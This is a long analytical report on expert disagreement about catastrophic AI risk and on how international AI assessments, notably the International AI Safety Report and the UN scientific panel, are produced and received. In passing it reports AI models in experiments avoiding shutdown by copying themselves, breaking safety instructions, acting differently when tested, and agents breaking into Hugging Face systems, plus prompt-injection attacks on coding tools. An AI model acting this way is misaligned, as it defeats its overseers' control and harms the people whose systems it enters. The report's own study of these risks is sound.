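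The ozone scientists at least agreed that measurements from balloons, aircraft and ground stations could settle their disputes, whereas AI researchers have not agreed on what evidence would settle theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that each estimate reflects one person's judgement of questions such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

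Laboratory demonstrations are the most direct evidence. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes experiments in which AI models learned power-seeking behaviour and took steps to avoid being shut down, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. Sceptics object that the experimenters set up the situation, often giving the model a goal and an obvious way to protect it. Defenders compare this to engineers crashing cars on purpose to test them. Such an experiment shows that a model can behave this way under certain conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether it could succeed against people trying to stop it. Researchers can therefore accept the same result and draw very different conclusions about the risk.

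Trends in what AI systems can do are another kind of evidence. One of Field's respondents complained that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a graph. The complaint has some merit in general, but recent experience counts against it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Later results suggested that this was a substantial underestimate.

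Solving programming problems differs from doing harm, however, and experts disagree about what the scores mean. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 22 percent thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks) already existed. About 52 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but if similar results hold more widely, researchers disagree about what AI can already do as well as about its future.

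Their forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In the AI Impacts survey, the typical researcher gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Forecasts that vary this much with wording are a poor basis for a precise assessment, but they can still show how opinion is changing, since the date for the first question was 2061 in the 2016 survey.

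Arguments about systems that nobody has built are the hardest to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A prediction that a future superintelligence will kill everyone is hard to refute in advance.

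Her objection is right about the final step of the argument but doesn't apply to the earlier ones. Researchers can test whether models deceive their supervisors, whether the deception gets worse as models improve, and whether training removes it. A confident claim that catastrophe will not happen is no easier to test than a claim that it will. Governments also prepare for some events that have never happened, such as a large nuclear war, based on arguments and partial evidence. They can reasonably ask experts to say which findings would change their minds, which few people on either side of this dispute have done.

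### The case that catastrophe is unlikely or distant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that powerful technologies change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt them, which usually takes decades and takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Their case does not depend on AI progress stalling. A system may be very capable without having power, because power depends on what people allow it to control. In the meantime, companies and regulators can use familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. On this view, AI could still do serious harm, but societies would have time to see it coming and respond.

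AI systems already break into other computers, but to kill people with a biological virus, an AI would have to get someone or something to make it. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that the process fails unless the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps are all right. He said that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too.

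People who expect catastrophe reply that an AI would not have to do the work itself. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project observed that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick someone into making the virus. This answers the objection that software cannot do physical work, but it does not really answer Xing's point about how often such work fails, because someone following an AI's instructions would face the same problem.

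The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is stronger. Slow adoption protects people only if organisations are willing to wait, and competition may push them to hurry. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked competition between developers or states among the most severe of the 24 risks, estimating a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. Criminals can also use a tool against hospitals and banks before those institutions adopt it.

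Much of this dispute is about whether the first serious accidents would come early enough, and be alarming enough, to make governments act. The forecasting panel also divided on this point. Its optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Whether governments would respond that way is a political question, and knowing how to build AI systems gives nobody special authority on it.

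### Values

Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors argue that the people who work on "AI safety" form an epistemic community with a distinctive culture. They trace it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, helped the community grow by paying for many projects on AI risk. The fund closed that year when his company, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community continued. Its members now work in AI companies, universities and policy organisations.

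Ahmed and co-authors worry that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have merged in this community. If they are right, agreement within it is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten forecasts from people who read the same forum, apply to the same funders and cite one another are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

One possible answer is that the word "safety" covers different groups. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, draws on the work of Ahmed and co-authors but treats safety as a "boundary object", a term that several communities can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights used safety to cover discrimination and called for independent audits. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, used it mainly for mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang points out that an AI model could meet either document's standard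 for safety and fail the other's.

Another answer, suggested by the surveys, is that the concern has spread well beyond the forums. Only about a tenth of the respondents in Field's sample were safety researchers, and most of the rest barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Yet 77 percent of the sample thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51 percent expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives. The respondents outside safety research may have picked up these ideas from the community through newspapers or colleagues, but they are not members of it in any useful sense.

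The origin of an idea also does not determine whether it is true. Haas's definition includes shared values, so showing that AI safety researchers have them is not in itself a criticism. It would be a criticism if those values kept the researchers from giving up a belief that the evidence had undermined, but neither side yet has clear enough evidence to test this.

Ahmed and co-authors describe only one community. They distinguish it from researchers in "AI ethics", who focus on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. People often present the two groups as opponents. Their values differ more in emphasis than in kind, since nobody in either camp favours extinction or discrimination. But research money and officials' attention are limited, and each camp fears that the other will use them up. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether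 it was not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

### Policy aims

Experts agree on two modest aims. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. For nearly every risk, the panel in the Delphi study assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with it to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It assigned much less to users and the public, though it judged them the most vulnerable.

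AI experts disagree on how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace and a slower pace each got 34 percent, and the current pace got 29 percent. Support for "much slower" nearly doubled in a year, from 5 to 9 percent, but remained a small minority. In Field's much smaller sample, the pace respondents preferred was closely related to whether they believed people could control AI, so the policy disagreement about pace may stem from a disagreement about causes.

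Other experts have different worries. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* lists lost jobs, weaker democracies and the capture of regulators by AI companies among their top concerns. People with these priorities might support strict rules for AI companies without having any view on whether AI will escape human control.

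### What experts from rival countries have signed

Despite this much disagreement among Western experts, some Chinese and Western scientists have signed surprisingly strong statements together. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mostly from China, North America and Europe. Bengio and three other computer scientists, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, helped convene the first meeting, in England in October 2023. Participants called for governments to register the most advanced models and for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

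The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known text. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton as well as Bengio and Yao, proposed red lines for AI. Under their proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its designers or regulators about these abilities. In Venice that September, participants asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them.

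These texts meet Haas's definition better than any of the survey results do. The signatories share a causal belief, that people may lose control of advanced AI, and they want particular policies because of it. The statements are good evidence that experts on both sides of the main political divide in AI share this worry. They are poor evidence of how many do, because the organisers invite the participants and someone who considers the danger negligible would have little reason to sign. The statements give no probability or date for a catastrophe. The Beijing text lists red lines but does not specify how inspectors would establish that a system had crossed one, or what should then happen to the developer.

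The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 came from a broader group and made more modest demands. It grew out of a government-supported conference in Singapore that April, where the more than one hundred participants from eleven countries included researchers from Chinese and American universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The text sets priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It argues that competitors can cooperate on some safety research because they all benefit from it, much as rival aircraft makers benefit from fewer crashes.

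A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent can support this programme as easily as one who puts it at 25 percent, which is presumably why so many different people signed it. The text does not estimate how likely the worst outcomes are, what governments should prohibit, or when companies should stop. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* instead avoided disagreement by being short. It is a single sentence stating only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

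### One community, several, or neither

By Haas's standard, AI experts are not one epistemic community. The researchers who expect people to lose control of advanced AI come closest, since they share a causal belief and several policy aims, and they socialise a good deal. Some of them are Chinese, as the international dialogues show. Researchers on present harms may form another community. Most people who publish on AI seem to belong to neither group. They have opinions about catastrophe when asked, but have not organised around those opinions.

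These groups agree on only a few points. Most experts would probably accept that AI already helps people to deceive and attack one another, that severe harm is possible, that nobody can yet guarantee control of much more capable systems, and that the subject needs more research. They disagree on how likely the worst outcomes are and on which evidence would settle the question. The ozone experts' agreement was also limited, but it included the mechanism of the damage, whereas AI experts still dispute the mechanism by which control over AI could be lost.

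A network of experts can still write a joint risk assessment on this basis, if it reports the range of views and not just an average. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed most over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a single average would hide the disagreement where a cautious government most needs advice. But reporting the range also lets governments choose the estimates that suit them. A government that wants to wait can accurately cite the quarter of researchers who put the danger at 1 percent or less, and one that wants to act can, just as accurately, cite the quarter who gave the highest estimates in the same survey.

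## How the international AI reports are written and agreed

Experts who disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe can still write a joint assessment, but somebody has to choose the authors, settle the wording and decide when the text is finished. The IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel each make these decisions differently, and the procedure affects which governments will trust the result.

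### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that an assessment needs three qualities to influence decisions. It is credible if its evidence and arguments seem scientifically sound. It is salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make and arrives before they make it. It is legitimate if the people it affects think the authors worked fairly and took account of their values and circumstances. Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so they vary from place to place. A report by ten professors from Stanford and Cambridge might seem legitimate in London but not in Nairobi, even if readers there could find no mistakes in it.

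Improving one quality of a report often weakens another. Another year of outside review would catch errors, but the AI systems it covers may be obsolete by then. Letting officials negotiate the text makes them more likely to think it fair, but scientists who watch the negotiation may trust the text less. Engineers at AI companies know things about the newest systems that professors don't, but their employers have a stake in what the report concludes.

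Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes the central dilemma: too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but complete isolation from governments makes the findings irrelevant to them. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from Oxford, makes recommendations for the UN Panel that are meant to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy.

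If a body publishes every comment on its drafts along with the authors' replies, scientists can check the reasoning and governments can see that the authors considered their objections. The main expense is a small amount of staff time.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects | The chair, whom the British government appointed, recruits the writers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them |
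| Who sets the questions | Governments approve the outline | The chair and writers, within the mandate from Bletchley | The Panel, within a resolution that excludes military AI |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside experts, then experts and governments | An advisory panel of government nominees, and outside reviewers | The members, who may consult outsiders informally |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The members |
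| How disagreement appears | Graded terms for confidence; a government may have its objection recorded | Descriptions of rival expert views | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |
| How long it takes | Six to seven years for a full cycle | About a year, with shorter updates in between | A year; about three months for the first report |

### The IPCC

Governments shape an IPCC report at the beginning and the end, and scientists write it in between. Experts propose an outline, which the member governments approve. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. The authors review published research and write a first draft, which other experts criticise. Experts and governments then review a second draft at the same time. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every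 comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies.

Delegates then meet to approve the summary line by line. The authors attend and can refuse wording that the chapters do not support, so governments can remove a true statement from the summary more easily than they can insert a false one. Governments accept the long chapters without negotiating their text, and the American delegation relied on this distinction between approving and accepting in 2018.

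IPCC authors also use standard language for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how much evidence supports it and how far experts agree on it. When they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for at least 90 percent. A delegate who wants to weaken "very likely" to "likely" therefore has to argue about the evidence.

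These reviews do not catch every error. The IPCC's 2007 assessment contained a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which had no proper scientific basis but still passed review. It appeared in a chapter, not in a summary that governments had approved. The episode contributed to an outside inquiry, and in 2011 the IPCC adopted its first policy on conflicts of interest, 23 years after it was founded.

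The main drawback of the procedure is that it is slow. Oweke puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years, and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The IPCC can work faster on a narrow question, but its report on 1.5°C of warming still took almost three years from the invitation. A description of AI capabilities that took even that long to approve would be out of date when it was published. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, the best AI score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026, according to figures in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

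### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and recruits its writers, and together they have full discretion over the content. About thirty governments and a few international organisations, including the European Union and the OECD, have nominated members of an advisory panel. These members comment on drafts, as outside reviewers do, but cannot veto anything. Under the report's published principles, the writers should summarise existing research and not recommend policies. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

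This arrangement produces reports quickly, but AI can still advance before they are published. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. After the writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note about the results before publication. To cover developments between editions, the team also published two short updates in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and their implications for risk and one on safeguards.

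The report's credibility depends largely on the reputations of its chair and writers and on the research they cite. Its legitimacy is weaker because one government commissioned it and hosts its staff, and a country outside the advisory panel has no formal way to influence it. An official on the panel can at least object in public, as Ireland's representative did in 2024, but readers can't tell from one person's dissent how many other members had similar doubts and kept quiet.

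The reports' scope is also a choice. The second edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, in keeping with its origin at Bletchley. This focus is more useful to officials worried about cyberattacks or loss of control than to a government whose main concern is that AI works badly in its citizens' languages.

### The UN Panel and the argument over its independence

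The UN Panel grew out of a temporary advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023. Governments agreed to create a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and began negotiating its terms in January 2025. The explicit exclusion of military AI first appeared in the draft of 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. On 26 August the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting where the Panel presents its work.

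Oweke says the hardest question was how independent the Panel should be from governments. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which states could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. They also wanted more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side, but he describes both positions in terms their supporters would probably accept.

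Most AI companies and well-known AI laboratories are in a few rich countries, so a panel chosen purely on scientific reputation would tend to come from those countries too. A formal link gives governments with few well-regarded experts of their own a way to be heard. Richer governments emphasised the damage to the Panel's credibility if, say, an authoritarian state could instruct the authors. They also needed a formal link less, since their researchers already dominate the literature the Panel reviews.

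The Assembly settled on a Panel that governments appoint but do not direct. According to the UN's FAQ on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in an open call in the autumn of 2025. After considering nominations from governments, the Secretary-General proposed 40 of the applicants, with no more than two of any nationality. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

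In the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides the rules on matters like conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules. This protects the Panel from governments in one sense, but its members also have to design their procedure while using it.

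Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and for responsibility over AI. Oweke says member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a group of agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The UN's FAQ says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the Panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration.

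The Panel's members wrote their first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They published it on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The UN had earlier described it as the Panel's inaugural annual report, but the members published it as a preliminary report. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a comprehensive report in 2027. The web page for the *Preliminary Report* links the next annual report to a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

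The *Preliminary Report* shows signs of haste. Its executive summary says automated laboratories discover new materials ten times faster, but the body says only that they produce more than ten times as much data in the search for them. A laboratory can produce a great deal of data without discovering anything. The summary also compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the body uses 1940. Neither slip matters much to the findings on risk, but a careful outside reviewer would probably have caught both. The Panel planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication.

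The UN Panel's members have also struggled to inform policy without prescribing it, as their mandate requires. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. The platform may well be promising, but whether the UN should host it is hardly a scientific finding, particularly when it comes from a UN panel. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects more broadly that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. This is true of every assessment, including the IPCC's, and is a reason for a panel to explain how it chose its topics. The UN Panel has not yet done so in any detail.

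### What the reports found on misuse and loss of control

The two reports agree fairly closely on misuse. In the February 2026 report, Bengio and his co-authors found that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They also reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They found it hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hold novices back.

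By July the UN Panel had newer evidence on cyberattacks. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI system must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score had risen from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in a year. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same ability helps defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The Panel noted both uses and wrote that the balance between attack and defense would depend partly on how widely defenders adopt AI.

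AI systems can also be attacked. The Panel cited tests in which attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding tools read, and got the tools to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. It also cited experiments on persuasion in which false claims by AI models were as convincing as true ones. Raters in those experiments judged that 15 to 40 percent of the claims made by models optimised to persuade were likely misinformation.

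The Panel was more hesitant about biological weapons. Its members wrote that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make and use an engineered pathogen, but listed the subject among those on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions. They also treated the military side of the question as outside their mandate, so governments will need another source to learn whether AI could help another state's weapons programme.

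The members wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools such as a web browser. In laboratory experiments, some AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good test results less reassuring. The Panel added that AI systems increasingly contribute to AI research, which could speed up progress and make control harder.

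### One finding in two wordings

The February and July reports differ more on how close loss of control might be. According to the February report, current systems lack the capabilities to cause it, but they are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies greatly. The UN Panel wrote in July that the risk of losing control of one or more systems "grows significantly" as they get more agency, and that present oversight cannot manage this risk adequately.

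The July passage gives only the direction of change, whereas the February text also described roughly where things stood and the disagreement among experts. "Grows significantly" gives no starting point, so it could equally describe a rise in risk from one in a million to one in a thousand or from 10 to 50 percent. The Panel did not say whether it still accepted the February judgement about current systems. It may have thought that five months of progress had made that judgement outdated, or its members may have been unable to agree on a replacement.

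In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the Panel has a mandate to document disagreement but smoothed it into a consensus. This is not quite fair on economics, where the Panel reported forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explained which assumptions account for the difference. The Panel also noted that experts disagree about AI's role in some recent elections. But the complaint is right about loss of control, where surveys of AI experts show at least as much disagreement and the Panel gave no range.

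Neither report uses graded terms like the IPCC's. Such terms would have helped, because the evidence supports different levels of confidence in different parts of the finding. The Panel could probably have expressed high confidence that no proven method exists for controlling much more capable agents, since few researchers claim to have one, but only low confidence in any estimate of how likely a disaster is. In the July press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is accurate, but science can guarantee the safety of very few things, so a minister could not judge from this statement how worried to be.

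The two reports' similar conclusions are also weaker evidence than they would be if different people had reached them from different material. Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the Panel, which wrote the second report and cited the first in support of several of its claims, including some on misaligned AI.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September, announced the Panel's first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel separated what had happened from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control,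 but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The September brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February report used the term more narrowly, for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An agent that escapes for a weekend could meet the September definition but would not meet the February one. A reader comparing the two could therefore conclude that the experts had become much more alarmed, when part of the change is in the definition. The incident is a good reason for greater concern, but the Panel's brief would be easier to follow if it explained how its definition relates to the earlier one.

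The brief also shows how the UN Panel trades credibility for salience. The members published it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. An IPCC-style review would have produced a more reliable analysis of the incident, but it would have come several years too late to be useful.

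### The dispute over conflicts of interest

The July press release described the Panel's members as "independent of any government, company or institution". They serve in a personal capacity, but several work for AI companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, a research leader at Google DeepMind, a research director at Meta and the chief scientist of Salesforce. These are presumably the four members who, by Oweke's count, have their main job at a large American technology firm. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models, and several more have founded technology companies.

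Governments can also create conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine expressed concern about a potential conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the UN's FAQ. As UN experts on mission, they are also bound by UN regulations on conduct and have promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source. Instructions are a fairly crude form of influence, and a company seldom needs to give them to an employee who expects to work there for another ten years and may sincerely share its view of the technology.

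Tucker and colleagues object that the *Preliminary Report* contains no declarations of individual members' interests. The report names the donors who support the Panel's secretariat, but not how much each gave, how much of that was in kind, or on what conditions. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions are not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from people hostile to the idea.

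Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with three other organisations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization, which faced a dispute over its influenza advisers' industry ties after the 2009 pandemic, discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. They want the Panel to follow the most open of these models and to add a committee with rules for when a member must step aside.

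The dispute grew on 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The UN can acknowledge that a conflict exists, or that a member has declared one, without conceding that it changed the findings. The UN has a disclosure rule because its officials expected some members to have conflicts.

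Such ties could bias the Panel in either direction. A company's employee might play down the danger to avoid regulation, while a donor who invests in AI and worries about extinction might want the Panel to emphasise catastrophe. Companies do not appear to have softened the *Preliminary Report*. The Panel wrote there that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems. But nobody outside the Panel knows what earlier drafts contained or who asked for changes.

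Tucker and colleagues suspect a bias in the other direction, towards the research interests of prominent members. They say the Panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave much less attention to the harms of existing systems. The *Preliminary Report* offers limited support for this, since it covers children's rights, neglected languages, jobs and elections at length. The criticism fits the press statements better, as both co-chairs emphasised the gravest dangers in July. The Panel's first brief was also about loss of control, although the example topics it had listed in July were subjects like the environment and child safety. But the incident at Hugging Face had happened in the meantime, and it would have seemed odd for a scientific panel to ignore it.

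Excluding everyone with ties to industry would deprive the Panel of needed expertise, because companies employ many of the people who understand frontier systems. Publishing the declarations and saying who took part in what would do less harm. For example, one member runs Microsoft's laboratory in Kenya, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, whose agents were the subject of the September brief. That member probably has nothing to do with OpenAI, but a published rule on recusal would save readers from having to guess. The IPCC took more than two decades to adopt a conflict policy, so gaps in the Panel's rules after a few months are understandable. But they matter more for AI, because the companies being assessed are also among the main employers of the experts.

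### Whether governments should approve the text

Tucker and colleagues also asked whether states might filter the Panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. The documents mostly rule this out. The Panel claims full discretion over the content of its first report, and no government has to approve it. Whether the lack of government approval is a strength depends on what approval achieves.

The best argument for approval is that it makes a report harder for governments to disown. By the end of an IPCC session, every delegation has read every sentence of the summary and had a chance to object. A summary approved after objections from both oil exporters and small island states is hard to dismiss as the work of one camp. Delegates also ask what sentences mean, which can force the authors to write more clearly.

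Approval would also give every country a formal voice in a field where most have little influence. The UN Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. But countries need people who can argue about technical text to make much use of a formal voice, and most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters and China about 15 percent, and their delegations would probably be the best prepared and have the most to protect. Although every country would formally have an equal say, approval could give these two governments a veto over findings about their own companies.

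Governments can veto text in the IPCC's summaries. In April 2014 they approved a summary on ways to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a lead author on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed most of the text on that subject because it might affect their position in negotiations. He suggested that the "Summary for Policymakers" had become a summary by policymakers. The underlying chapter remained public and unchanged, but few ministers read the full chapters.

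The delay would do even more damage in AI. If the Panel had needed consensus among governments for its brief on the Hugging Face incident, any state that wanted to protect or embarrass OpenAI could have delayed the brief until after the meeting it was meant to inform. Governments might eventually have agreed only on the undisputed point that the incident showed a need for further study.

Approval is also less binding than its supporters hope, as the United States showed when it refused to endorse the 1.5°C report. A government that wants to avoid a conclusion will use any procedural argument it can find. Under the UN Panel's rules, it can simply point out that it never agreed to any of the text.

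The Panel could gain some of the benefits of government approval without giving governments a veto. Governments could comment on a full draft, and the Panel could publish their comments and its replies, so that any objections would have to be public. States could also help to choose the questions, as they do in the IPCC, and leave the answers to the experts. This would partly provide the link that developing countries asked for in 2025, though richer countries might still see it as a channel for pressure. Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a UN assessment with broad participation should run alongside an independent report on advanced AI, which is roughly the present arrangement. The independent writers could respond quickly to new evidence, while the UN Panel took the time for a proper outside review. So far, the UN Panel has worked at least as quickly as the independent writers,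 by giving up much of that review.

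## What governments have done with the AI assessments

Governments do not have to approve the AI reports, so they never have to say whether they accept the findings. Evidence of acceptance must come from declarations, votes, speeches and laws. The table sorts the main government actions into the four levels of acceptance. "None shown" means that governments dealt with a danger but gave no sign that an assessment was the reason.

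| Date | Act | Level |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Twenty-eight countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration | Taking part, and endorsing one broad finding before the international report existed |
| January 2025 | About thirty governments, including the American one, have advisers on the first full International AI Safety Report | Taking part |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, which draws partly on that report | Acting |
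| February 2026 | Twenty-nine countries have advisers on the second report; the United States comments on drafts but declines to sign | Taking part |
| February 2026 | 117 states vote to appoint the UN Panel; the United States and Paraguay vote against | Taking part |
| July 2026 | The EU and Ireland speak well of the *Preliminary Report* in Geneva | Noting or welcoming |
| September 2026 | The United States and China agree to a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | None shown |
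| September 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord | None shown |
| November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General calls at Bridgetown for a framework on AI risk | None yet, since the call is addressed to governments |

### Bletchley and the two full reports

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments at Bletchley Park promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, which led to the International AI Safety Report. They also promised to develop "risk-based policies" at home, but each country could choose how. Computer Weekly counted twenty-eight countries behind the text, including the United States and China.

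The signatories also stated that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. A minister described this to the UK Parliament as an initial mutual understanding of the risks. No large group of governments has since come closer to endorsing a finding, and these governments did so before anyone had written the international report. Experts probably still influenced the text through a discussion paper on frontier AI that the UK government had published for the summit. The finding was easy to endorse because, like the scientists' own joint statements, it gives no probability or date.

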